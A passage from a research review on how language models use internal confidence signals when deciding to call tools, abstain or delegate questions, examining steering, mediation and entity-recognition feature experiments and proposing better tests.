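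Some identified causes of the decision to call a tool are the format template, the verb in the request, and how well the request fits the tool. These can lead a model to use tools sensibly even if it doesn't estimate what it knows. For example, a user who writes "find" usually wants a search, while one who writes "discuss" usually doesn't.

Behavioural evidence also gives reason to doubt that models call tools mainly because they lack knowledge. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) measured models' knowledge by their average accuracy over 1,024 attempts at each problem, and found that greater knowledge did not lead to fewer tool calls. Uncertainty could still influence the decision but be outweighed by other factors.

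### Could "tool unnecessary" features carry confidence?

In Gong and colleagues' account, the prompt makes the model tend to search by default, and the suppressing features weaken that tendency when a search is unnecessary. If those features were also active when the model had a confident answer, the model would search when it lacked knowledge because nothing suppressed the default. This would not require a feature that represents uncertainty itself.

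The evidence so far gives this idea little support. The features respond to words like "discuss", and the experiment with "review" suggests that the surrounding computation concerns whether the user wants what the tool does. The default may also be weaker for questions than for coding tasks. With Cheng and colleagues' prompts, Qwen3-8B searched on only 22% of all TruthfulQA questions. Suppressing features may be active on most questions whether or not the model knows the answer, or a plain question may never create the default.

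Testing the idea requires a contrast in knowledge in place of the contrast in verbs. A researcher could ask Qwen3-8B for the birthplaces of many equally obscure people, always in the same words and with the same search tool. The comparison would pair a person whose birthplace the model gives correctly in every trial without tools with one for whom its answers vary. The pairs must not depend on whether the model searches, or the features would differ for that reason alone. The experiment would then have three parts:

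1. Measure how strongly the suppressing features write against μ̂ on each question, and where the activation ends up along μ̂ at layer 24. If the features carry confidence, they should write more strongly when the model knows the answer.
2. On questions the model can't answer, set these features to their values from the matched questions it can answer, and count the searches. Then make the reverse change. As a control, make changes of the same size to suppressing features that respond to the verb but not to knowledge.
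3. Repeat the comparison with "find" and "discuss" in the request. This would show whether knowledge changes the same features as the verb or different ones.

If the features differ with knowledge and swapping their values changes the number of searches, confidence affects the decision through them. If only the position along μ̂ differs, confidence affects the decision through something other than these features. If neither differs but a probe can still tell the two groups apart, the model has information about its knowledge that doesn't reach this decision state. It is hard to guarantee that the two groups are equally obscure in the training data, so a stronger version would teach the model some of the facts, as in the test proposed earlier for search training.

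Removing the five suppressing features produced many more tool calls, even though it moved analysis requests only 5.30 units along μ̂, less than a tenth of the 60.06-unit gap between the two kinds of request.

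## Steering confidence and the choice to hand a question over

The action vectors described so far came from what a model did or how a user worded a request. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), a group at Google DeepMind, started from the model's confidence instead. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, they measured how confident models were when they had to answer, then tested whether this confidence affected what the models did when they didn't have to. Most of the experiments let models *abstain* (give no answer). Only the last let them delegate, by asking an oracle for advice.

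This is the most direct evidence so far that confidence affects a model's choice to hand a question over, but some of the supporting measurements already include that choice.

### Confidence with and without a way out

The researchers took 1,000 questions from SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, and gave each one four possible answers. One question asks who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 and offers Linus Pauling, Michael Sugeno (the right answer), Kazuo Tanaka and Golden Gate. In the first phase, the model had to reply with a number from 1 to 4. Its confidence, C, was the probability it gave to the number it chose, after a correction for overconfidence:

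p = softmax(z/τ)

z is the model's raw scores for the answer numbers, and softmax turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Dividing z by a constant τ greater than 1 makes the probabilities more even without changing which one is highest. The researchers used another 1,000 questions to find the τ that brought confidence closest to accuracy.

In the second phase, the same questions came with an added option 5. The prompt said that some questions might have no correct answer and that the model should choose 5 if no answer seemed clearly correct, although every question had a correct answer. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, chose option 5 on 56.6% of the questions. It got 69.1% of the others right, compared with 63.7% of all questions in the first phase.

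Kumaran and colleagues then predicted the second-phase choice from first-phase confidence:

P(option 5) = σ(b₀ + b₁C + b₂D)

D measures how easy the question is, using GPT-4o's accuracy over 20 runs, and the b's are fitted weights. For GPT-4o, a 0.1 rise in confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 percentage points. Confidence predicted abstention much better than D, how easily a Wikipedia search found relevant text, or the question's topic and wording. It also predicted abstention in the three other models, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B.

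Since the confidence scores came from a run without option 5, they can't simply reflect the model's preference for that option. But the association between confidence and abstention is modest. GPT-4o's confidence alone had a pseudo-R² of 0.106, where 0 means predicting no better than the overall abstention rate does and 1 means perfect prediction. The control for topic and wording is also limited, because it reduces each question to ten numbers that keep only 23% of the variation in a standard numerical summary of its meaning. Cues in the remaining 77% could affect both confidence and abstention.

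### Moving abstention from 66.5% to 7.0%

In the third phase, the researchers tested causation by steering Gemma 3 27B, an open model whose activations they could edit. Without steering, the model abstained on about 28% of the questions.

To find a direction, the researchers went back to second-phase runs and took the activations at the last token of the prompt. For each run they calculated a margin:

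m = (highest probability among options 1 to 4) − (probability of option 5)

The researchers built a steering vector using only questions that Gemma had answered correctly. They took the average activation for 25 questions with large margins and subtracted the average for 25 with small margins. They scaled this vector to 3% of the residual stream's typical length, multiplied it by values between −2 and 2, and added it to one layer at a time while Gemma answered 500 new questions.

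Gemma abstained on 66.5% of questions at the strongest low-confidence setting and 7.0% at the strongest high-confidence setting, averaged over edits at layers 30 to 40. The rate changed steadily between the two. The researchers compared steering with no steering, but not with steering in random directions. General damage to the model is still an unlikely explanation, because it would not be expected to move abstention this far in opposite directions depending on the sign of the steering.

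The edits also look moderate. Going from one extreme to the other changed the margin by about 0.43 on average, less than the natural difference of 0.50 between the two groups of 25. By contrast, Esakkiraja and colleagues needed edits many times larger than the natural difference to flip most tool calls. However, the 0.43 and 0.50 figures describe the model's output. Because the edits were scaled to 3%, we can't tell how they compare with the natural difference between activations, so it is unclear whether the activations stayed within their natural range.

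Steering acted much like a change in how cautious Gemma was, and did little to separate the questions it would get right from those it would get wrong. When steered to the low-confidence extreme, Gemma answered 33.5% of the questions and got 59.2% of those right. At the high-confidence extreme, it answered 93.0% and got 53.7% right. If the second set of questions includes the first, Gemma's accuracy on the additional questions was about 51%, compared with 59.2% on the first set.

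In this phase, Gemma could choose option 5 to indicate that no answer was clearly correct, but it could not hand the question to an oracle. The change of 59.5 percentage points is therefore evidence about abstention. Showing a similar effect on delegation would require a separate test.

### A measure of confidence that includes the choice

A weakness of the steering vector is that adding it could raise confidence or could just make the model less likely to choose option 5, which is to abstain. In the large-margin group, the average probability was 0.64 for the best answer and 0.12 for option 5. In the small-margin group, it was 0.29 and 0.27, so Gemma was nearly as likely to abstain as to give its best answer. The vector therefore points from questions on which Gemma almost abstained to questions on which it was much more likely to answer.

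Confidence is part of the difference. If we leave out option 5 and rescale the other probabilities to add up to 1, the best answer has a probability of about 0.73 (0.64/0.88) in one group and 0.40 (0.29/0.73) in the other. Neither group contained actual abstentions. The vector therefore mixes confidence in the answer with an inclination to abstain, and we don't know which produced the effect.

Kumaran and colleagues addressed a similar question with a *mediation analysis*, which estimates how much of an effect passes through some intermediate quantity, the mediator. They used two mediators:

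- The *confidence shift*, M₁, is the change in the highest probability among options 1 to 4, minus the change in the probability of option 5.
- The *policy shift*, M₂, is the change in how likely the model is to abstain at a given level of confidence. The researchers fitted one curve to unsteered runs and another to steered runs, each predicting abstention from the highest probability among options 1 to 4. M₂ is the gap between the two curves at the probability the steered model gives on that question.

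The effect through each mediator is the product of two regression coefficients. The first, a, is the change in the mediator per unit of steering. The second, b, is the change in the log-odds of abstaining, log[p/(1 − p)], per unit of the mediator, with the steering strength and the other mediator held fixed. High-confidence steering lowered the odds of abstaining, with a total effect of −0.82 per unit of steering.

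| Path from steering to abstention | a | b | Effect | Effect ÷ total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the confidence shift | 0.11 | −5.15 | −0.55 | 67.1% |
| Through the policy shift | −0.0038 | 56.6 | −0.22 | 26.2% |
| Neither | | | −0.32 | 39% |

These percentages add up to 132%, so they are not shares of a whole. Kumaran and colleagues acknowledge that effects in a logistic regression do not simply add together, but they conclude that steering works mainly by redistributing confidence, because the first path is the largest.

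That conclusion is circular. M₁ is simply the change in the margin m. Gemma always gives the option with the highest probability, so it abstains when option 5 has a higher probability than every real answer. In other words, it abstains when

m(before steering) + M₁ < 0

The starting margin and M₁ together determine whether the model abstains. Any edit that changes this choice must change M₁, whether the edit acts on confidence or only on the choice.

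Suppose the best answer has a probability of 0.30, the other three answers share 0.30, and option 5 has 0.40, so the model abstains. If a steering vector only halves the weight of option 5, the probabilities after rescaling are 0.375, 0.375 and 0.25, and the model answers. The best answer's probability has risen by 0.075 and option 5's has fallen by 0.15, so M₁ is 0.225. Under the analysis, this would count as a shift in confidence, although the model's relative preferences among the four answers haven't changed.

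The five probabilities must add up to 1, so a fall in one tends to raise the others. This also affects the correlation of −0.89 that Kumaran and colleagues found between the change in the best answer's probability and the change in option 5's, which they interpret as a coherent redistribution of confidence. The policy shift has a related problem, because they fitted its curves to the abstentions themselves.

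Their later results support the objection. In the fourth phase, GPT-4o's confidence in the real options, measured while option 5 was available, correlated with abstention at −0.91, compared with −0.69 for first-phase confidence. They describe the fourth-phase measure as "post-decisional", meaning that it already reflects the decision, so they use first-phase confidence to predict behaviour. But they built the steering vector and M₁ from probabilities measured with option 5 available.

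A better mediator would leave option 5 out:

C′ = (highest probability among options 1 to 4) / (total probability of options 1 to 4)

In the invented example, C′ is 0.5 both before and after the edit. Better still, the researchers could add the steering vector in the first phase, which has no option 5, and see whether the model's confidence in its answer changes. Until then, the steering result shows that the direction controls abstention, but the mediation analysis adds little evidence about whether it does so by changing the model's confidence.

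*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) reduces the circularity with a study of a newer model, Gemma 4 31B. It steered the model along one direction related to the confidence the model states in words and another related to confidence from token probabilities, after removing from each the part it shared with the other. Steering along either direction changed how often the model abstained. Rating an answer is a different output from choosing to abstain, so the stated-confidence direction is less likely to contain the choice by construction. But it may still contain part of the decision if, as the paper's main finding suggests, stated confidence follows the model's commitment to an answer more than the answer's correctness.

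### When option 5 means asking an oracle

In the fourth phase, the model could delegate a question instead of answering it. The researchers prompted it to estimate silently how likely its answer was to be correct, to give the answer if this was above T%, and otherwise to output 5, "which means you wish to seek the advice of an oracle LLM". They varied T from 0 to 100 in steps of 10. Each trial ended when the model output a number, so the oracle never replied.

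The models consulted the oracle more often as T rose and less often when their first-phase confidence was high. For each model, the fitted regression gives the threshold at which it is equally likely to answer or consult:

T₅₀ = shift + scale × C

where C is now in percent. A model that followed the instruction exactly would have a shift of 0 and a scale of 1, so at 80% confidence its T₅₀ would be 80%.

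| Model | Abstained in the second phase | Shift | Scale | T₅₀ at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | −97.6 | 1.80 | 46% |
| Qwen 80B | 43.8% | −52.3 | 1.49 | 67% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 82.0% | −8.5 | 1.05 | 76% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27.2% | 1.0 | 0.66 | 54% |

DeepSeek came close to following the rule. GPT-4o was far more cautious when the prompt told it to consult the oracle only if its confidence was below 46%. It still consulted the oracle half the time when its confidence was 80%.

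Adding confidence to a statistical model that predicted delegation from the threshold T alone raised the pseudo-R² for GPT-4o from 0.11 to 0.24. Confidence measured in one setting therefore helps predict delegation in another, which is stronger evidence than a correlation within a single prompt. The researchers varied T, however, not confidence. They argue that the instruction leaves confidence unchanged because first-phase confidence predicts the choice at every threshold. But first-phase confidence was measured in a separate run without the instruction, so the instruction could not have changed it.

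Gemma's behaviour depended on the wording of the prompt. With the original prompt, it consulted the oracle on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold T reached 80%. The researchers generated 20 paraphrases and used the one with which Gemma always consulted the oracle at a threshold of 100%. Gemma is also the model they steered, and its confidence influenced delegation only after they had found a prompt that made it delegate.

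The prompt also includes a rule that a model would normally have to work out itself. Abstaining makes sense when a wrong answer is worse than none, but whether to delegate also depends on the other answerer. Suppose the model has probability q of being right, the other answerer has probability r, and both are free to use. The model should then delegate whenever q < r, so it should always delegate to a free, perfect oracle.

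*Nudgeability* (2026) uses a free and perfect oracle as a control. If a model rarely consults it, the effort of writing a good tool request can't be the reason. In the main experiments, the researchers interrupt a reasoning model's chain of thought, insert an expression of confidence or doubt, and let the model continue. They conclude that reasoning models follow these signals without tracking their own competence. The inserted text influenced tool calls and moves in the grid world similarly.

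### Choosing between oneself and a teammate

Ackerman (2026) introduced the *Delegate Game* in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*. In the game, a model has to compare itself with a teammate whose performance on earlier questions it has seen. It can answer each new question or pass it to the teammate, and its goal is to maximise the team's correct answers. Ackerman designed the game so that a model could succeed by using its confidence without having to report it.

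*How Self-Aware Are LLMs?*, an interim report on the game, covers nine models on GPQA, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. Six of them were more accurate on the questions they chose to answer themselves than on the full set. Token probabilities were available for two of these, and the entropy of their answer probabilities in a separate run predicted delegation. A one-standard-deviation rise in entropy multiplied the odds of delegating by 5.2 for Grok 3 and 8.1 for GPT-4.

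The models also relied on surface cues. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to delegate SimpleQA questions whose answer was a person, even though it answered them about as accurately as other questions. On the same dataset, entropy no longer significantly predicted Grok 3's choices once the analysis controlled for features such as topic and question length. As with Model B in the first section, some apparent effects of uncertainty may come from features that accompany it.

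### Directions found where delegation is impossible

Steering can help separate these possibilities if the direction comes from uncertainty alone. *Reusable Uncertainty Representations Support Metacognitive Behavior in Llama-3.3-70B* (2026) comes closer to this than the Gemma experiment. It looks for directions in the residual stream that track the model's uncertainty between the options of a factual multiple-choice question. It then tests whether the same directions also track the model's stated confidence and its choice to delegate, and whether steering along them changes that choice.

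The directions transferred across datasets and to both of the other outputs, and steering along them changed when the model delegated. This is one of the few experiments that link a direction fitted to uncertainty with the act of handing a question to another answerer.

To see why the design helps, we can divide the difference in average activations between uncertain and confident questions into three parts:

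v = v(uncertainty) + v(inclination to opt out) + v(other features)

The last part might include obscure names or technical wording. Gemma's steering vector contained all three, because option 5 was available when the researchers recorded the activations and its probability was part of the margin. In the Llama experiment, the researchers fitted the directions while the model was answering questions, using its uncertainty between the answers as labels. This fitting did not directly include a preference for delegating, so the finding that steering changes delegation is more informative.

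If hard questions contain more technical terms, a direction fitted to uncertainty may also encode technical wording, and the model could delegate in response to the wording. Matching easy and hard questions on their use of technical terms would reduce this problem.

The second part may not vanish completely either. Kumaran and colleagues trained a classifier to predict Gemma's second-phase abstention from its first-phase activations, recorded before option 5 was available. The classifier's AUC was 0.77 even after they controlled for both token-probability confidence and confidence stated in words. Controlling for the full set of answer probabilities, question difficulty and wording lowered this only to 0.75. Gemma's activations therefore contain something that predicts abstention and that neither measure of confidence captures, though Kumaran and colleagues don't know what it is. A direction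 fitted to uncertainty in Llama could include something similar.

The Llama study also found that its directions acquire "abstention-related output semantics", meaning that they become associated with words about not answering. This fits the idea that the model uses uncertainty to decide whether to hand over a question, but it also means that steering could raise the scores of those words directly. Wu and colleagues' control for tool names, which removes the part of a direction aligned with the output weights, would help test for this.

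### Why ablation gave weaker evidence

Removing the directions from Llama-3.3-70B affected behaviour less, and more selectively, than adding them. The study concludes that the directions are sufficient to influence delegation but "not uniquely necessary". In Che and Li's terms, steering establishes control, but sufficiency would require the same effect at natural values.

Steering a direction can have a strong effect even when ablating it has a weak one, for several reasons. The model may have a second route to the same decision, like Model D in the first section, which searched if either of two signals was high. Uncertainty may also lie along several directions, so that removing one leaves enough in the others for the model to make the same decision. Or the direction may affect delegation mainly when an experimenter pushes it beyond its usual values, as in Model C.

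Ablation can help tell these apart. In Model C, removing the signal would have no effect. If removing the direction lowers delegation on uncertain questions by more than removing a random direction does, even a small effect suggests that the model ordinarily uses some of the information in that direction. The Llama results therefore favour partial use over a pathway that only steering can activate, although the ablation evidence is not strong.

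Researchers could remove more directions one at a time to test whether the model has a second route to delegation or its uncertainty is spread over several directions. After each removal, they would train a new probe for answer uncertainty and measure delegation. If delegation stopped depending on question difficulty at about the point where the probe failed, the signal was probably spread out. If delegation still depended on difficulty after the probe failed, the model was probably using something else, such as the question's topic.

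### Training a model to hand questions over

Fine-tuning is another way to study the link, because it can change how a model uses its uncertainty without teaching it new facts. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* studied Llama-3.1-8B on two tasks. In the Explicit Confidence Task, the model states its confidence, which the researchers compare with its uncertainty between the answer options in a separate run. In the Delegate Game, the model either answers the question or defers.

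The pretrained model's stated confidence agreed with its answer uncertainty better than chance. Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, improved the agreement, and fine-tuning on the tasks improved it further. Training on the Delegate Game also improved stated confidence, even though its labels were "answer" or "delegate", not confidence levels.

Llama's confidence ratings also improved, which suggests that the training taught it more than when to write the word "delegate". The study's explanation is that the model already had a weak signal of its uncertainty, and that training connected this signal to both its delegation decisions and its confidence ratings. Changes in the activations support this. After training, the activations from which the model produces a confidence report contained more information about its answer uncertainty, and the directions for reported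 confidence aligned with those for answer certainty.

The same transfer could occur if training taught the model which kinds of question it tends to get wrong. For example, a model that learned to delegate chemistry questions could also learn to report low confidence on them, without using any signal specific to the individual question.

The researchers intervened on the relevant directions, which changed the model's confidence reports while largely preserving the accuracy of its answers. This is evidence that the directions affect what the model reports, but it leaves open whether they affect delegation. The installation test proposed earlier for search training could examine that by counting delegations instead of searches.

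Other work suggests that such transfer is not automatic. *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models* (2025) trained models either to rate their confidence in one answer or to say which of two questions they were more likely to get right, and found that the gains were specific to the task. This result would be surprising if models had one general uncertainty signal that was equally available to every output. Training may instead build a separate connection for each format, and the Delegate Game and the confidence task may happen to use the same connection.

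Some large gains from training are also hard to attribute to the model making better use of its own confidence. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) reports that the correlation between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.04 to 0.73 after fine-tuning. However, the 0.04 is for confidence that models without fine-tuning stated in words, and the 0.73 is for a linear probe trained along with the model. Part of the improvement may therefore come from reading the activations directly.

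### Where in the answer confidence appears

A confidence signal can affect a decision only if it exists before the model decides. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) traced when the signal forms in Gemma 3 27B. Their prompt contained a trivia question, the model's earlier answer, a line break, and instructions to rate its confidence using one of ten categories, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The prompt ended with a colon, and the model then gave its rating.

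In these models, a token can attend only to earlier tokens, so the activation at the line break can contain information about the question and answer but not about the instructions that follow. If that activation already encodes confidence, the model computed that confidence before processing the request for a rating.

Steering at the line break changed the confidence rating, with the largest effect at layers 21 to 25. Steering at the final colon also changed it, but mainly at layers 30 to 35. Steering at the last token of the answer had an effect too, while steering at the answer's first token or at the token just after the line break had none. Confidence thus seems to form as the model finishes processing its answer and then, several layers later, to reach the position where the model writes the rating.

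The researchers then copied the whole activation at the line break from one question to another. Copying from a question with a low rating lowered the rating of a confidently answered question, and copying the other way raised a low rating. These changes were larger than those caused by copying between two questions with similar ratings. Like Che and Li's installation test, the experiment used an activation value that occurs naturally, but it copied everything stored at the line break rather than just one direction.

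To trace the route, they blocked attention between particular tokens, using a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9:

| Blocked connection | Most affected layers | Ratings changed |
|---|---|---|
| Line break to answer | 22–28 | about 20% |
| Final colon to line break | 30–36 | about 21% |
| Final colon to question and answer | none | about 10%, as in a control |

So information passes from the answer to the line break, and from there to the final colon. With the longer prompt, blocking the link between the line break and the final colon had no effect, possibly because the information also travels through the many tokens between them. Each block left most ratings unchanged, which suggests that the information takes several routes here too.

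The rating reflects more than the probabilities of the words in the answer, which explained only 8.4% of its variation. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues conclude that the model evaluates its answers automatically. "Automatically" may be a little strong, because the prompt opens by announcing an answer that the model gave earlier, which could encourage it to evaluate what follows. In the same experiments, a probe could also read confidence at the token after the line break, but steering there had no effect, so the activity at that token was associated with confidence without controlling it.

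The line break would be a good place to test delegation without the circularity of the abstention experiment. After the model's answer and the line break, researchers could add an offer to pass the question to an expert who is right, say, 80% of the time. They would copy the line-break activation from a question the model answered with low confidence to one it answered with high confidence, and count how often the model accepts the offer. Since the offer comes after the line break, the copied activation can't contain a response to it. Varying the expert's accuracy would show whether the model compares its confidence with that accuracy or just hands over more questions whenever its confidence is low.

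However, this signal forms only once there is an answer to evaluate, and a model usually has to decide whether to search before it has written one. Multiple-choice questions partly avoid the problem because they supply candidate answers. Even with these questions, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues could not decode confidence from token probabilities or stated confidence at the end of the question, before Gemma had processed the options. At the end of the prompt, the activations explained up to 58% of the variation in the first measure and 39% in the second.

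The results of the Delegate Game fit this pattern. Models that delegated well on multiple-choice science questions gained little or nothing on SimpleQA's short-answer questions, unless the prompt showed how they had done on earlier ones. *How Self-Aware Are LLMs?* suggests that seeing the right answer among the options may produce a signal of familiarity, which an open question doesn't provide. To decide whether to search before drafting an answer to an open question, a model would need a signal that forms while it reads the question, such as whether it recognises a person's name in it.

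## Entity-recognition features tested at natural values

As a language model processes a question, some of its features respond to whether it recognises the name in the question. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found such features in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and showed that steering them could make the model decline questions or invent facts. Che and Li later set the same features to values that occur without intervention, and found much smaller effects.

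All these experiments tested whether models declined to answer. The models had no search tool and could not pass the question to anyone else, so the results are only indirect evidence about what makes a model search.

### Latents for familiar and unfamiliar names

Ferrando and colleagues collected nearly 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They had Gemma complete statements about each one, such as one naming a film's director. They counted an entity as known if Gemma got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest.

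They then applied sparse autoencoders to the residual stream at the last token of each name, the *entity token*. To find latents that respond to unknown entities, they computed a separation score for each one:

s = (share of unknown entities on which it is active) − (share of known entities on which it is active)

A latent that is active on every unknown entity and no known one scores 1. Swapping the two terms gives the score for known entities. A latent might detect only obscure songs, so the researchers ranked latents by their lowest score across the four entity types. The highest-ranked latents were in the middle layers.

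The top unknown-entity latent is active on "Wilson Brown", a non-existent player, and "Turquoise Submarine", a non-existent Beatles song. The top known-entity latent is active on "LeBron James" and "Yellow Submarine". On the titles of 283 songs released after the model's training data ended, the unknown-entity latent was active 53% of the time and the known-entity latent was active 6% of the time.

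Ferrando and colleagues found evidence that the latents do more than track how surprising the text is, which was a possible explanation because an unfamiliar name is also a less predictable string of tokens. On ordinary web text, the correlation between a latent's activation and the probability the model had given the token was 0.07 for the known-entity latent and 0.00 for the unknown-entity latent.

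### Steering towards refusals and invented facts

The researchers found the latents in Gemma's base version, which has no training as an assistant. They then steered the chat version, which sometimes declines to answer a question by writing that it lacks the information. For a latent with direction d, they added αd to the residual stream at the entity token and at the tokens that close the user's message, with α between 400 and 550. This is about twice the typical length of the residual stream vector in the layers they steered.

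On 100 questions about unknown entities, steering with the unknown-entity latent made the model refuse to answer almost every time. Steering with the known-entity latent slightly reduced refusals, and the model made up an answer to a question about Wilson Brown that it otherwise refused to answer. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and in Llama the known-entity latent did not reduce refusals.

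In one example, the response changed with the strength of the edit (α). When asked for the birthplace of Leo Barnhorst, a player unknown to it, the unsteered model answered Berlin. At α = 200 it wrote that it had no access to real-time information, and at α = 400 that it could find nothing about him. At α = 700 it responded with a clarifying question about the correct spelling of the name, but this came from a single run at a strength well above the one the researchers chose for their experiments.

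Ferrando and colleagues also altered the model's weights so that no component could write along the unknown-entity direction, and the altered model declined far fewer questions. Because this test removes the direction everywhere, it is better evidence than steering that the model ordinarily uses the direction, but it also removes anything else that components write along it.

### Attention to the name

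To answer a question about a player, the model has to move facts from the player's name to the end of the prompt, where it begins its response. In Gemma, early attention heads gather the parts of the name at the entity token. Later heads, called *attribute-extraction heads*, carry facts from there to the last position. For "Kawhi Leonard", for example, one head in layer 18 promotes the words "Clippers" and "Raptors", and another in layer 20 promotes "NBA" and "basketball".

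These heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Steering with the unknown-entity latent lowered their attention even to known names, and steering with the known-entity latent raised it. To check whether the reduction was specific to the unknown-entity latent, the researchers compared it with ten random latents. It lowered attention significantly more than nine of the random latents did in Gemma 2 2B and more than all ten did in Llama, but it significantly outdid only one in Gemma 2 9B.

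The steered model may therefore decline partly because it recalls fewer facts about the name, and not only because a feature directly promotes refusal. Failed recall might lead to either a refusal or a search, depending on what the prompt allows, while a feature that directly promotes refusal might not affect search at all.

### A default of not answering in Claude

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced a related mechanism in Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a replacement model from 30 million interpretable features to map which features contributed to a given output. They then tested the map by changing those features in Claude itself.

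When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude apologises and says it has no record of him. A group of "can't answer" features promotes this response. Features that are active on nearly any message to the assistant activate this group, so declining seems to be the default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen the group's activation. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known entities and known answers inhibit the "can't answer" group, and Claude replies "Basketball".

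Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Claude declines to answer unless something inhibits that default. Gong and colleagues found a similar arrangement for tool calls, except that the default was to act, and features that signal "no action needed" suppressed it.

A model can recognise a name without knowing the answer. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous one he did not write. Several known-entity features were weakly active, apparently because Claude recognised his name, and they inhibited the "can't answer" features. When Lindsey and colleagues strongly suppressed the known-entity features, Claude declined to answer. A model that used the same signal to decide when to search would tend to search when asked about obscure people, but fail to search when asked for obscure facts about famous ones.

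The interventions support parts of this account. Activating the known-answer features made Claude name a sport for Batkin, such as chess, but activating the unfamiliar-name features did not make it decline the question about Jordan. Lindsey and colleagues report that their interventions had to be "quite high" relative to the features' ordinary activations, and conclude that their circuit is only part of the mechanism. Like Ferrando and colleagues' steering, these interventions leave open what the features do at ordinary values.

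### Setting the latent to an ordinary value

Che and Li first confirmed that the two Gemma latents separate known from unknown entities in held-out data, with an AUC of 0.87 for the known-entity latent and 0.75 for the unknown-entity latent. They then repeated the published steering with the unknown-entity latent at α = 400. On 400 questions about unknown entities, the share that the model declined rose from 33.0% to 79.0%.

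Che and Li used a language model, which they had checked against human labels, to judge whether each response declined to answer. Ferrando and colleagues had instead searched for stock phrases. Searching for those phrases in the same steered responses gives 92.3%, so that method somewhat exaggerates the effect, but steering still clearly controls the behaviour.

Che and Li next set the latent to one of two fixed values, only at the entity token, in 400 new questions. The natural target was close to the 95th percentile of the latent's ordinary values, and the high target was the value the published steering produces.

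| Edit to the unknown-entity latent | Value at the entity token | Questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| None | Median 4.8, highest 31.7 | 37.0% |
| Natural target | 15.5 | 38.5% |
| High target | 117.8 | 49.0% |

The natural target raised refusals by 1.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to 4.2. The high target, nearly four times the highest value seen without an edit, raised them by 12 points. This matches Model C in the first section, where a signal affects the decision only at values it never reaches without an intervention.

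Adding one unit along the latent's direction raises its value by about 0.28. Moving the latent from its median to the natural target takes about 38 units, roughly a tenth of the 400 used in the published steering. Ferrando and colleagues measured average changes in attention at α = 100, which would raise a typical value to about 33, just above the highest ordinary value. Their evidence on attention is therefore much closer to the natural range than their evidence on refusals.

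Che and Li's experiment does not test natural values at the tokens after the entity, although much of the published steering effect seems to depend on those tokens. The published steering edited both the entity token and the tokens after it, and raised refusals by 46 points. Producing the same high value at the entity token alone raised refusals by 12 points.

Another test of the known-entity latent compared two names for the same entity. Over 500 pairs, Gemma's accuracy was 11.2 points higher when a question used the common name, such as the video game title *Battlefield Play4Free*, than when it used a rare alias, such as "BFP4F". Copying the latent's value from the common-name prompt into the rare-name prompt changed accuracy by −0.2 points, whereas copying the whole residual stream vector at the entity token raised it by 10.6. The information that made the common name useful was therefore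 present at the entity token, but this latent didn't carry it.

### Three ratios

A null effect at one fixed value doesn't show how much of the ordinary difference between known and unknown entities a feature accounts for. Che and Li measure this with the three tests from the first section, using matched pairs of questions of the same type, one about a known entity (K) and one about an unknown entity (U). Let D(K, k) be the share of known-entity questions that the model declines when the feature has its own value, k. Let D(K, u) be the share when the researcher replaces that value with u, from the matched unknown-entity question. D(U, u) and D(U, k) are the corresponding shares for unknown-entity questions. The natural difference is

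Δ = D(U, u) − D(K, k)

*Installation* puts the unknown entity's value into the known entity's prompt, and *removal* does the reverse:

installation ratio = [D(K, u) − D(K, k)] / Δ

removal ratio = [D(U, u) − D(U, k)] / Δ

For *downstream rescue*, let E be the refusal rate on unknown-entity questions after an early edit that lowers both the feature and refusals, and R the rate after restoring only the feature at a later layer. Then

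rescue ratio = (R − E) / [D(U, u) − E]

A ratio of 1 means that the feature accounts for the whole effect, and 0 means that it accounts for none. The installation ratio measures sufficiency, and the larger of the other two ratios measures how much the model uses the feature.

Their experiment on Llama 3.1 8B gives a worked example. Here the feature was a difference-of-means direction from known to unknown entities, at the entity token in layer 15. They fitted it on separate entities. Among 400 pairs, Llama declined 120 of the known-entity questions and 299 of the unknown-entity ones, a difference of 179. The ratios follow from the counts after each edit:

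- After installation, it declined 280 of the known-entity questions, so the ratio is (280 − 120)/179 = 0.89.
- After removal, it declined 287 of the unknown-entity questions, so the ratio is (299 − 287)/179 = 0.07.
- After an edit in layer 12, it declined 249 of the unknown-entity questions. Restoring the direction in layer 15 raised this to 262, so the ratio is (262 − 249)/(299 − 249) = 0.26.

The table gives the results for all the features they tested. The last row concerns grammar instead of refusals and serves as a control.

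| Feature | Model | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity latent | Gemma 2 2B | 0.12 | 0.07 | not tested |
| Known-entity latent | Gemma 2 2B | 0.05 | 0.20 | not tested |
| Difference-of-means direction | Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Difference-of-means direction | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| 147 subject–verb agreement features | Pythia-70M | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

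The ratios for the two latents are small but imprecise, because they rest on only 148 pairs. The 95% interval is −0.10 to 0.34 for installing the unknown-entity latent and 0 to 0.39 for removing the known-entity latent, so the data are consistent with either latent having no effect or accounting for a third of the difference. Gemma's difference-of-means direction is clearly better than the latents when removed (95% interval 0.46 to 0.77), but not clearly better when installed (0.12 to 0.42).

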